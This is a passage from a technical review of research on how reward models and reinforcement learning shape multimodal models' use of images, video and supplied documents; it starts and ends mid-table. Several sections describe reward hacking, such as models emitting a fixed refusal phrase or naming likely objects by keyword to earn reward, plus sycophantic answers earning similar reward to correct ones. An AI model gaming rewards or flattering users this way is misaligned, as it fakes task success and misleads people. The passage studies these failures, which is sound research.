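| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, scores outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. The Skywork results without the question support this, but the Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained from selection. With the wrong question, both Llama models did worse than no selection, so they must have been comparing the solution with the question. A written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and conditions, so the question adds little when both are present. QRM-Llama3-8B's scores,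 by contrast, barely changed even with the wrong prompt.

### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model's bias passes directly into the ideal policy for its rewards. If the reward for an answer about an image is $r_1(m,q,y)+r_2(q,y)$, where only $r_1$ depends on the image, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid m,q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\;e^{\,r_1(m,q,y)/\beta}\;e^{\,r_2(q,y)/\beta}.$$

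The last factor is the same for every image, like the text-only factor $e^{g(q,y)}$ in DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer's $r_2$ is 0.5 higher than another's, this factor multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 148, whatever the picture shows. Reinforcement learning would push a model towards answers with a higher $r_2$ even if the model could read the picture perfectly.

A reward model can also fail to distinguish between two answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes how a sycophantic model, which goes along with a user's opinion and ignores contrary evidence in the prompt, may earn about the same reward as it would for a correct answer.

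Choosing among finished answers shows the effect without further training. Li, Wen and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question with InternVL2-8B and kept the one their reward model scored highest. GPT-4o graded the results on three benchmarks.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
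| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Using the ordinary RLHF-V reward model to select among InternVL2's answers gave worse results on MM-Vet than using no selection, and the same happened with the POVID model on LLaVA-Bench. Reweighting improved every result and raised these two above the results without selection.

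Mao and colleagues also trained policies, using reward models to choose the best and worst of a Llama model's responses and running DPO on those pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, the policy's length-corrected win rate was 30.5 per cent with an ordinary reward model and 40.6 per cent with theirs. RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed prompt-response pairs to the reward model's training data, reached 39.5 per cent, so changing the data was enough to get most of that improvement.

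## What reinforcement learning on correct answers teaches about images and video

A reward model may favour long or cautious responses, but an automatic check only compares the model's final answer with the known solution. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether or not the model used the picture. When training with this check raises scores on visual benchmarks, developers often conclude that the model has become better at interpreting images. Several groups have tested that conclusion by training models on picture problems without the pictures.

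### Geometry problems without diagrams

Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They rewarded only correct answers and kept the image encoder frozen. Some runs included the diagrams, while others replaced them with captions or a plain grey canvas, or used no image at all. The table gives the average gain in accuracy on 601 new problems across three runs of each kind.

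| Trained with | Tested with diagrams | Tested with grey canvases | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +0.238 | +0.019 | +0.036 |
| Captions | +0.171 | +0.024 | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | +0.015 | +0.044 |
| Grey canvases | +0.125 | +0.014 | +0.032 |
| *Accuracy before training* | *0.175* | *0.090* | *0.068* |

Training on grey canvases produced 52 per cent of the gain from real diagrams, and training with no image produced 57 per cent. The grey-canvas share was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 78 per cent (95 per cent interval 64 to 92). That model answered 141 of the 601 problems correctly before training, 290 after training with diagrams and 257 after training with grey canvases. Its results come from one training run with diagrams and one with grey canvases.

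In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on Geometry3K with three kinds of damaged input, an approach they call Hallucination-as-Cue. They replaced every diagram with a blank image, swapped it for the diagram from another problem, or kept the diagram and deleted the conditions and question from the text. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics benchmarks with their normal images.

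| Training on Geometry3K | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Intact problems | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The smaller model kept about half of its normal gain under each kind of damage, much as in Ye and colleagues' runs. The larger model gained about as much from damaged problems as from intact ones, and it gained most from random diagrams. That lead of 0.7 points in one comparison is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better for training, but the right ones evidently added little to these scores. *Thinking with Deltas* similarly reports that training with blank images raised accuracy on MathVista from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent.

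The pattern held for other training data. On MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, training with blank images produced 83 per cent of the normal gain for the smaller model and 88 per cent for the larger. Even with CLEVR, whose questions concern pictures of simple objects and seem impossible to answer without them, blank images produced 72 per cent of the normal gain for the smaller model and a slightly larger gain than real images for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the tests were still mathematics benchmarks, which would have reflected little of any improvement in inspecting CLEVR's pictures.

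Zhang and colleagues also take the runs with deleted text as evidence that reinforcement learning makes poor use of images, because those models did no better than the blind ones even though they had the diagrams. This evidence is weaker because deleting the text often deleted the question, so the model had to infer what to solve for from an arrow or a question mark in the diagram.

#### How a model earns reward for problems it cannot see

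GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With blank images, the smaller untrained model answered 7.6 per cent of Geometry3K problems correctly, and the larger one 9.7 per cent. If every problem had the same chance of success, about 33 per cent of the smaller model's groups of five answers would be mixed, and about 40 per cent of the larger model's, which is enough to train on.

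Some of the rewarded answers are lucky guesses. But if the text gives part of the problem, a response that applies the right theorem to an imagined diagram should be correct more often than one that applies the wrong theorem. Training would then favour sound reasoning on average, even though the model invented every description of the diagram. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation.

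Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics and 22,000 mathematics problems meant to be unsolvable from the text alone, then blacked out every image for training. Accuracy on normal test problems still rose. They attribute the gain to regularities in wording, answer options, formulas and typical answers across a large collection of problems, which can exist even if each problem is unsolvable without its image.

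To test this, they deleted increasing amounts of the text as well. With a quarter of the text gone, blind training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVerse by up to 26.6 points. With all of it gone, the gain was almost zero. On another mathematics test, MMK12, the gain fell from 19.0 points to less than one. In mathematics, answer options were a visible source of shortcuts. In physics, deleting any single type of text, such as numbers or formulas, usually left some of the gain. These figures are peaks over a training run, which tends to overstate gains in noisy runs, but the difference between 26.6 and nearly zero is far too large to be explained that way. The blind gains therefore came from the text, but deleting all of it removes both the material for reasoning and the regularities that help guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

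### Why the gain still needs an image at test

Ye and colleagues' blind-trained models lost most of their gains when tested without the diagrams, so they had not simply learned to guess from the question.

The likely reason is that answering a geometry question takes two skills, reading the diagram and using its facts to solve the problem. Let $r$ be the chance that the model reads the diagram correctly and $s$ the chance that it then finds the solution, so accuracy is roughly $rs$. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.35, which gives the untrained model's accuracy of 0.175. If blind training raises $s$ to 0.60 without changing $r$, accuracy with diagrams becomes 0.30, which is what the models trained on grey canvases scored. Without a diagram, $r$ is close to zero, so raising $s$ barely improves accuracy. The split between $r$ and $s$ is invented, but any split gives the same pattern.

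Results with captions fit this account. When Ye and colleagues replaced the diagrams with captions at test time, models trained with diagrams scored about 0.10 higher than the untrained model, and those trained on grey canvases scored about 0.06 higher. Part of what the models learned therefore helps when facts are given as text.

The models' gains do not seem to come only from learning to state answers properly. On 104 of the 601 problems, the untrained model's response contained no answer that the scoring program could extract, but on the other 497, training with grey canvases still produced 51 per cent of the normal gain. Xiang and colleagues also tested this by measuring gains only after 90 per cent of responses had earned the reward for correct format. From then on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21.2 points on MMK12 when trained with images and 19.1 without. On MathVerse it gained 9.6 with images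 and 3.9 without, so images made a clear difference there.

Gains from training on blank images do not always depend on having real images at test time. On the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 2.3 points whether the test images were real or blank. Some questions on those benchmarks state most of the facts in words, and others have answer options that a model can learn to choose between.

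### Better reasoning is still a gain

A blind-trained model that answers more problems correctly when given their diagrams is more useful to anyone who wants the answers. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in physics to choosing the right law, manipulating equations and calculating accurately. These skills remain useful outside the benchmark, unlike a habit of picking the most common answer option.

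Some visual problems also need little from the image. MathVerse presents its problems in several versions, which put different amounts of the information in words. After normal training on Geometry3K, Zhang and colleagues' larger model gained 5.0 points on the versions with the most text and between 0.8 and 1.9 points on the three with less. When the question already gives the lengths and angles, reasoning from the text is a good way to solve it, so relying little on the diagram isn't a flaw.

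Training images do help. They accounted for about half of the smaller Qwen model's gain on Geometry3K. In physics, Qwen3-VL-4B improved clearly more on two outside benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, when trained with images than without them. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gained 4.8 points in accuracy on visual tasks that depend less on language after training with rewards for correct answers. It improved on most types of task. Visual tracking benefited least, perhaps because following a line through a tangle is hard to put into words and this training mainly encourages longer and better-organised verbal reasoning.

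The blind gains do make a rising benchmark score weaker evidence of better perception. Showing that perception has improved requires tests in which the main difficulty is finding and reading something in a picture.

### Finding and reading points

Ye and colleagues tested their Geometry3K models on counterfactual pairs of plots. In one task, an arrow marks a point and the model reads its coordinate. In the other, the grounding task, the question gives only the point's name, so the model has to find it among others.

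Training with diagrams raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at reading values at marked points by 0.143, and training with grey canvases raised it almost as much, by 0.138. Since the image encoder was frozen, the language part of the network must have become better at using the encoder's output. Accuracy at finding a named point hardly changed, rising by 0.018 with diagrams, with an interval that includes zero, and falling by 0.028 with grey canvases.

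Each of the three grey-canvas runs failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, often the same pairs. All three runs got 40 of the same individual plots wrong, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 instead of −1. On 29 of those 39, at least one model trained with real diagrams made the same mistake. The training images can't have caused errors that also appear without them, so training may have strengthened tendencies the model already had.

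#### Longer training

In two further runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with real diagrams throughout.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Grounding, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.400 |
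| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

By the end of training, both models were far better at Geometry3K than before but four or five points worse at finding a named point. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. The deficit was negligible at step 200 but clear at step 400, when the intervals for both runs excluded zero. In the first run, 137 of the 601 Geometry3K problems switched between right and wrong from step 100 to step 400, though the net gain was only three.

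These runs were longer than the earlier ones, trained the image encoder, used unfiltered problems, and included a format term in the reward. Any of these differences might have caused the loss. The grounding task also uses coordinate plots, which are unlike most geometry diagrams, so the model may have been losing a skill that its training rarely required. Whatever the cause, someone who chose a checkpoint by its Geometry3K score would have missed the decline.

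The 7-billion-parameter model did better, gaining 0.035 on the grounding task and 0.038 on a second version with newly generated plots after 100 steps with diagrams and a frozen encoder. Both intervals exclude zero. With grey canvases it gained 0.012 and 0.013, which could be chance. It therefore seems to have learned something from the images, although the gains from the two kinds of training differ by only about 0.02, with one run of each. Neither kind improved its ability to find a point in a crowded plot from a description such as "the lowest point", but it made large gains at that when trained on scenes built to require it.

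### The gap between text and images

Another way to look for visual learning is to present the same problem in words and in pictures. *SeePhys Pro* has 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first is entirely text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third moves the labelled quantities there too, and the fourth puts the whole problem into one image. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored on average 13.4 percentage points lower on the image-only version than on the text-only version. 100 Chinese high-school students did slightly better on the image-only version.

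The gap between accuracy on the text and all-image versions ought to shrink if reinforcement learning taught models to use diagrams, but it grew when Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on their physics problems. Training with images raised accuracy from 9.9 to 18.3 per cent on the text version and from 6.4 to 10.8 per cent on the all-image version, which widened the gap from 3.5 to 7.5 points. Training with black rectangles in place of the images raised accuracy to 20.9 and 13.0 per cent, a gap of 7.9 points.

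Part of that growth reflects higher scores. Before training, the model's score on the all-image version was 65 per cent of its score on the text version. Afterwards, the figure was 59 per cent with normal training and 62 per cent with blind training. In relative terms, the model became only slightly worse at transferring its skill to images.

A more direct experiment varies how much of the figure's information the training text repeats. In *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used PGPS9K, a set of geometry problems with fully annotated figures. The full text and the figure each contain everything needed to solve the problem, while the partial text leaves out whatever the figure shows. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on both versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

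| Training | 3B, full text | 3B, partial text | 7B, full text | 7B, partial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 18.1 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Full text | 62.1 | 44.8 | 74.2 | 53.8 |
| Partial text | 51.2 | 50.5 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixture | 61.6 | 56.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Full text, then partial | 59.8 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 66.3 |

Training on full text widened the larger model's gap from 7.8 to 20.5 points, and the gap kept growing throughout training. Training on partial text narrowed it to 3.0 points but lowered average accuracy by about two points. The images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the text allowed the model to skip.

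Even so, full-text training raised the larger model's accuracy on partial-text problems by 24 points, compared with 30 points from training on those problems directly. Redundant text mostly slowed the learning of whatever part of the skill is visual, rather than preventing it. For both models, training on the mixture also gave better results on partial-text problems than training on partial text alone. This may be because full-text examples teach geometry while partial-text examples teach a model to read figures, and it needs both. Yao, Wu and colleagues recommend starting with full text and then switching, although on PGPS9K the simple mixture worked better for the smaller model.

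### Medical images

Zafar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions of it that another project had trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions. One version was trained on 23,000 text-only questions and the other on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. They tested all three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answers that change with a random image (%) | Accuracy lost with a random image (points) |
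|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 48.2 | 12.7 |
| Trained on text | 56.2 | 50.0 | 10.5 |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8 | 39.8 | 10.0 |

The model trained with images had the highest accuracy and changed its answers least often when the image changed. The evidence is stronger for the drop in sensitivity, which amounts to 34 of the 400 questions, more than twice its standard error if the two models' results are treated as independent. The rise in accuracy is only nine questions and could easily be chance.

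Results on PMC-VQA, the source of the training questions, look most like a text shortcut. Accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent with the right images, but from 29 to 48 per cent with blank images and from 25 to 44 per cent with wrong ones. The model became much better at answering PMC-VQA questions without the relevant picture, but this did not carry over to the other three benchmarks, where accuracy with blank images stayed the same or fell. The lower sensitivity on those benchmarks may therefore have another cause, such as steadier answers, some of which are right for both pictures.

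Readers can't tell this from the model's written explanations. After training with images, 43 per cent of the model's responses described something in the picture but gave an answer that stayed the same when the picture changed, compared with 38 per cent for the original model. On the pathology benchmark PathVQA, the model trained on text scored 65 per cent with wrong images and 56 per cent with the right ones. Zafar and colleagues read this as a sign of text shortcuts, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Their comparison also isn't a matched blind control, because the two trained models learned from different questions.

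### Rewards that check less than the answer

In all these experiments, the reward required a correct answer. Rewards without that requirement give a model more ways to avoid using the image. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language without using vision as a primary form of it in multimodal models.

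In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward, which they call "outcome-only", scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. It did not check whether the answer was correct. A second reward added points for keywords from a reference answer. A third also used keywords to add points for naming visual evidence and subtract points for hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of responses that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classed as reward hacking.

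| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer reduced hacking at every size. Checking for visual evidence by keyword then raised it again by two to three percentage points, since a model can name likely objects without finding them in the picture. On questions about charts, Yao, Wang and colleagues had a vision-language model judge the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They attribute the drop to the more reliable check, which is plausible, but the task was also different.

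Larger models did less reward hacking, but size did not make up for a bad reward. After reinforcement learning with the structure-only reward, the judge rated the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than its earlier ones on 54.9 per cent of questions. In a chart experiment that rewarded only format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

They also compared algorithms under an extreme reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. A model that always gives the phrase ignores both the question and the image. Hacking rates were 48 to 53 per cent with GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, while GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the spread. If one of five answers contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it $(5-0.2)/2.4 = 2$, the same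 as if the rewards were 1 and 0. With DAPO, the smallest model hacked as often as it did with RLOO, but the 8-billion-parameter model hacked only 45.5 per cent of the time. Models trained with GRPO were also the slowest to reach a high reward, so some of GRPO's apparent resistance to hacking may just be slower learning.

### When a video model's answers stop depending on frame order

Most of these studies compare a model before and after training. Xu instead followed one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step as it learned to answer questions about videos. The reward combined correctness with a small bonus for format, minus a penalty:

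$$R = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h, \qquad h = a\cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{scrambled}} = \hat y_{\text{original}}]$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $\hat y$ is the model's answer to either the original video or a scrambled version with its frames in random order. The indicator $h$ is 1 when the answer is correct and stays the same after scrambling. The penalty has strength $\lambda$, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary reward. Xu measured the visual-hacking score, which is the share of answers that stay the same after scrambling, using 640 questions about the order of events from a different set of videos.

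With no penalty, the score stayed at about 0.75 to 0.78 until step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at 0.91. A second run with another random seed followed almost the same curve and reached 0.90. Xu calls this rise the onset of the shortcut. But the score was already far above the 0.2 expected from random answers, so most of the insensitivity to frame order came before the onset. The score would also rise in this way if the model were learning to answer more questions correctly from single frames, because its answers would become more stable.

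Stronger penalties lowered the final score. The first three columns of results below show Xu's averages for the plateau, in per cent, and the others are calculated from them by subtraction.

| $\lambda$ | Unchanged answers | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed | Wrong and unchanged | Wrong and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 | 20 | 19 |
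| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 | 10 | 35 |

Xu notes that accuracy fell by 27 points, less than the 43-point fall in the visual-hacking score, and suggests that the penalty removed inflated accuracy and left a core of answers based on the video. The breakdown is less encouraging, because from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=2$ correct answers that depended on frame order rose by 13 points, while wrong answers rose by 27. By far the largest increase was in wrong answers that changed after scrambling.

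The reward itself may explain this. With $\lambda=1$ and the right format, a correct answer that changes after scrambling gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0.1, and a correct answer that stays the same gets 0. For any $\lambda$ above 0.9, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer that stays the same. The penalty therefore discourages correct answers based on a single revealing frame, even when one frame is enough. It also uses the same scrambling as the visual-hacking score, so a lower score shows that training reduced the behavior it penalized, but is weaker evidence that the model attends more closely to the video. Testing that would require a different method, such as counterfactual pairs of videos.

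#### Early and late penalties

The timing results are the most practical part of Xu's study. With $\lambda=2$, the penalty suppressed the score early, though with larger fluctuations. With $\lambda=1$, the score climbed to about 0.89, nearly as high as without a penalty, before falling to 0.67. Xu uses hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, only as an analogy for the difference between fast formation and slow reversal.

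Xu then took checkpoints from three stages of the training run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda=1$. When the penalty started before the onset, the score ended at 0.60. When it started during the onset, the score fell only to about 0.74 to 0.78, and when it started after the shortcut had settled in, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that a modest penalty works best in a critical window before and around the onset.

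An early penalty may well work better, but the evidence for a critical window is weak. There is only one run for each starting point, and the runs started from different scores. The early run fell by about 0.16 from its starting score, and the late one by up to 0.13. The run that had $\lambda=1$ from the first step also does not fit well with the idea that an early penalty prevents the shortcut, because its score still rose to 0.89. That run then had up to 150 steps to recover, three times as many as the late intervention, so the late penalty may just have needed longer. Xu describes the work as a case study of one model with one kind of penalty, and leaves open whether the onset would come at the same point, or as sharply, in models of other sizes and designs.

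## Parametric memory against a supplied document

The models in the image and video experiments already relied on their inputs in established ways before reward training began. Researchers can more easily trace from the start how a model comes to rely on memory or a document, because they can train a small language model on invented facts and control how often each one appears.

### How pretraining text sets the preference

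In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They wrote several paraphrased biographies of each person and trained an eight-layer transformer on them. Every 100 steps, they tested the model in three ways. To test recall, they asked about people in the training text without supplying a document. To test context use, they asked about a person the model had never seen and supplied that person's biography along with those of two other unseen people. To test conflict, they asked about a person from the training text and supplied a biography with altered facts.

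When each fact appeared only once per training document, the model learned to recall facts from memory but not to read them from a supplied document. It couldn't use a biography even for a person absent from its training data, so it always answered from memory when a biography contradicted what it had memorized. Nothing earlier in such a training document helps to predict a fact, so training didn't reward using earlier text.

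Kim and colleagues then put two paraphrased biographies of each of three people into every document and shuffled the six paragraphs. The first mention of a fact still requires recall, but the model can copy the second from the first. Models trained this way learned both skills, starting with context use. That order makes sense because one copying skill works for everybody, whereas recall requires learning each person's facts and a way to retrieve them. When the document contradicted what they had memorized, however, these models consistently followed the document, even on facts they could recall with high confidence. Copying had never caused an error in training, because the earlier paragraph was always right.

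Kim and colleagues next altered facts in a document's leading paragraph with a probability of 1, 5 or 10 per cent and left the later paragraph correct. Even at 1 per cent, the model followed the document early in training and then shifted to memory as its recall improved. The errors limit how accurate copying can be, and once recall is more accurate than that limit, memory is the better source. Copying from the document carries the same small penalty, $c\lambda$, as copying captions when a share $c$ of them are wrong.

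The reversal also damaged the model's ability to use documents. By the end of training with 1 per cent errors, it answered only 31.5 per cent of questions about strangers correctly, although the supplied documents contained the answers and memory could not help. Its attention had moved from the document to the person's name. Kim and colleagues suggest that the copying mechanism decayed from lack of use. This goes further than blocking, in which an established cue only prevents a new one from being learned.

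In those runs, every person appeared equally often. In real text, a few people appear often and most appear rarely, so Kim and colleagues also drew people from a Zipf distribution, in which the person of rank $r$ appears with frequency proportional to $1/r$. With 50,000 people, the most common 5 per cent account for about 74 per cent of appearances, and the rarest 5 per cent for less than 0.5 per cent. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on questions about strangers.

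| Share of altered facts | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

The model kept using the document because it never learned enough about rare people to answer from memory. With 1 per cent errors, it came to rely on memory for the most common people and on the document for the rarest, including some whose true answer it could recall. When frequencies were skewed but there were no errors, this division did not appear, and the model favoured the document however confident its memory was.

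These results come from a small model trained on artificial text, but real pretraining follows a similar course. Kim and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All of the models followed the document early in training and then shifted towards memory, and the largest ended up relying on memory the most. Nobody varied Pythia's training text, so the tests don't show whether the shift has the same cause as in the small model.

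### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning changes the preference a model has at the end of pretraining. In Kim and colleagues' conflicts between memory and document, Pythia-6.9B followed the document in 5 per cent of cases before tuning and 78 per cent after tuning on TULU, a collection of instructions and responses. For Olmo-7B, the figure rose from 39 to 72 per cent.

This seems to contradict Goyal, Baek and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning can make models rely less on documents. They tested models throughout tuning, and Llama2-7B's average reliance on the document rose from about 30 to 60 per cent during tuning on TULU, then fell to around 35. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would therefore also have shown a small increase. On questions about fictional world events, reliance rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before declining. The difference in the size of the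 effect between the two studies remains unexplained, since both groups tuned Pythia-6.9B on TULU but used different questions.

Reliance on documents often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, and scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after that peak. Goyal, Baek and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline using Alpaca, another instruction dataset. They removed the 5 per cent of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, and the model still became less likely to repeat a false capital given in a document. They then kept only the examples that came with a supplied text, about 30 per cent of the total, and the decline remained. Reliance fell even when the model was trained on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers word for word.

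Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the supplied text prevented most of the decline. Goyal, Baek and colleagues call examples that need the text "context-critical". "What instrument did Emmy play?" is one, because only the passage can identify Emmy's instrument. The same question about Einstein is redundant if the model has already learned that he played the violin. Redundancy can also arise within an answer. If the text names a country and the task is to list its five top scorers, the model can infer the country from the first scorer in the answer and produce the other four without using the text again.

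#### Why reliance rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that receives a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". Its scores for the possible answers are

$$z = \sigma_c\, W\phi(c) + \sigma_s\, W\phi(s) + \sigma_r\, W\phi(r),$$

where $\phi$ turns each word into a vector, $W$ turns that vector into scores, and the attention weights $\sigma$ add up to 1. In a context-critical example, only the context term favours the right answer, so training raises $\sigma_c$. In a redundant example, the subject term favours the right answer more strongly than the context term does, so training raises $\sigma_s$.

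Each example's pull grows with its error, $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. In a made-up example, the error starts at 0.9 on context-critical examples and 0.3 on redundant ones. If the two kinds are equally common and pull equally hard per unit of error, the net pull is 0.6 towards the context. Once the model has learned to read the context, the errors might fall to 0.05 and 0.15, leaving a net pull of 0.1 towards the subject.

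The proof covers only two training steps at a suitable learning rate, with $W$ frozen, so it shows that a reversal can happen but gives little indication of when it would happen in a real model. A further result identifies a more gradual cause of the decline. When $W$ can change too, training also teaches the model the answers to the context-critical examples, which slowly makes the context in them redundant. Adding examples of pure factual recall also pulls the model further towards the subject.

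The remedies helped on some tests but lowered scores on others. Goyal, Baek and colleagues added passages with swapped names, equal to 10 per cent of the Alpaca data. The model then relied more on altered biographies, which resemble those passages, but was no more likely to change a famous quotation when told to. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 per cent. They attribute this drop to the swapped passages, which discourage answers that agree with known facts, as SQuAD's usually do. Adding only 1 per cent to TULU avoided this harm but helped very little. Updating only the weights that control attention helped on the fictional events but not on the biographies or quotations. Even the filter that removed redundant examples lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

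#### Failing to read without a conflict

Tuned models can also miss information that doesn't contradict anything they know. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* tested whether eight tuned models could find a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park within a long, unrelated text. Most missed it more often than their pretrained versions did. Without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, the tuned models recovered and sometimes did better than the pretrained versions. Tuning had left the skill intact, but the markers made the models use it less. The models also paid less attention to the user's words when the markers were present.

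Forcing the attention back recovered part of the lost performance on the search task but slightly lowered scores on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic. A gentler method used attention to identify the training instructions that depended on the user's text, between 10 and 23 per cent of each dataset, and marked them with a special token. A user can add the same token to a question later. This method raised accuracy on SQuAD by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In the largest improvement, Llama-2-7B tuned on the ShareGPT dataset found 70 per cent of the search task's keywords instead of 34, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

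#### Tuning that weakens recall

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of training data that developers usually mix. The researchers tuned three base models on about 29,000 examples, once with relevant documents and once without. When documents were available at test time, the models trained with documents averaged 3.8 to 6.3 points higher across 11 datasets than those trained without. The gains were larger on a set of altered documents, where the Llama 2 model's accuracy rose from 54.1 to 75.1 per cent.

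The same models were worse at answering from memory. Part of the reason seems to be that they had learned fewer new facts, because they could copy the facts from the documents instead of storing them. When Lee and colleagues trained models on false facts, those trained without documents memorised the false facts more strongly, and forgot more of the true facts they had learned earlier, than those with a document to copy from.

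The reliance on supplied input also carried over to images. Vision-language models built on the document-trained versions did slightly better on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, with gains of 0.4 to 0.9 points. When Lee and colleagues trained a single model on both kinds of data, an even mixture gave the best balance. Keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether a document was present worked better, though that choice doesn't depend on whether the document is correct.

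### Rewarding a model for following the document

A more direct way to increase reliance on documents is to train on documents that contradict what the model knows. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a set of such documents called ConFiQA. They took facts about well-known people and things, had GPT-4 write a passage containing each fact, and replaced the key name with a different one throughout. Some questions need one fact, and others need a chain of two to four. In one chain, the footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić leads the United States, so the faithful answer to a question about the head of state of Moore's country is Komšić.

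Newer and larger models followed these documents less often. On the one-fact questions, Llama2-7B gave the document's answer 61.5 per cent of the time, Llama3-8B 35.8 per cent and GPT-4o 12.1 per cent. This fits the pattern in Pythia, where larger models came to rely more on memory.

Context-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss. The prompt $x$ is the altered document and the question, the preferred answer $y_w$ uses reasoning based on the document, and the rejected "stubborn" answer $y_l$ uses reasoning based on the true facts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the document's answer.

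| Model | One fact, before | One fact, after | Chain with one altered fact, before | Chain with one altered fact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
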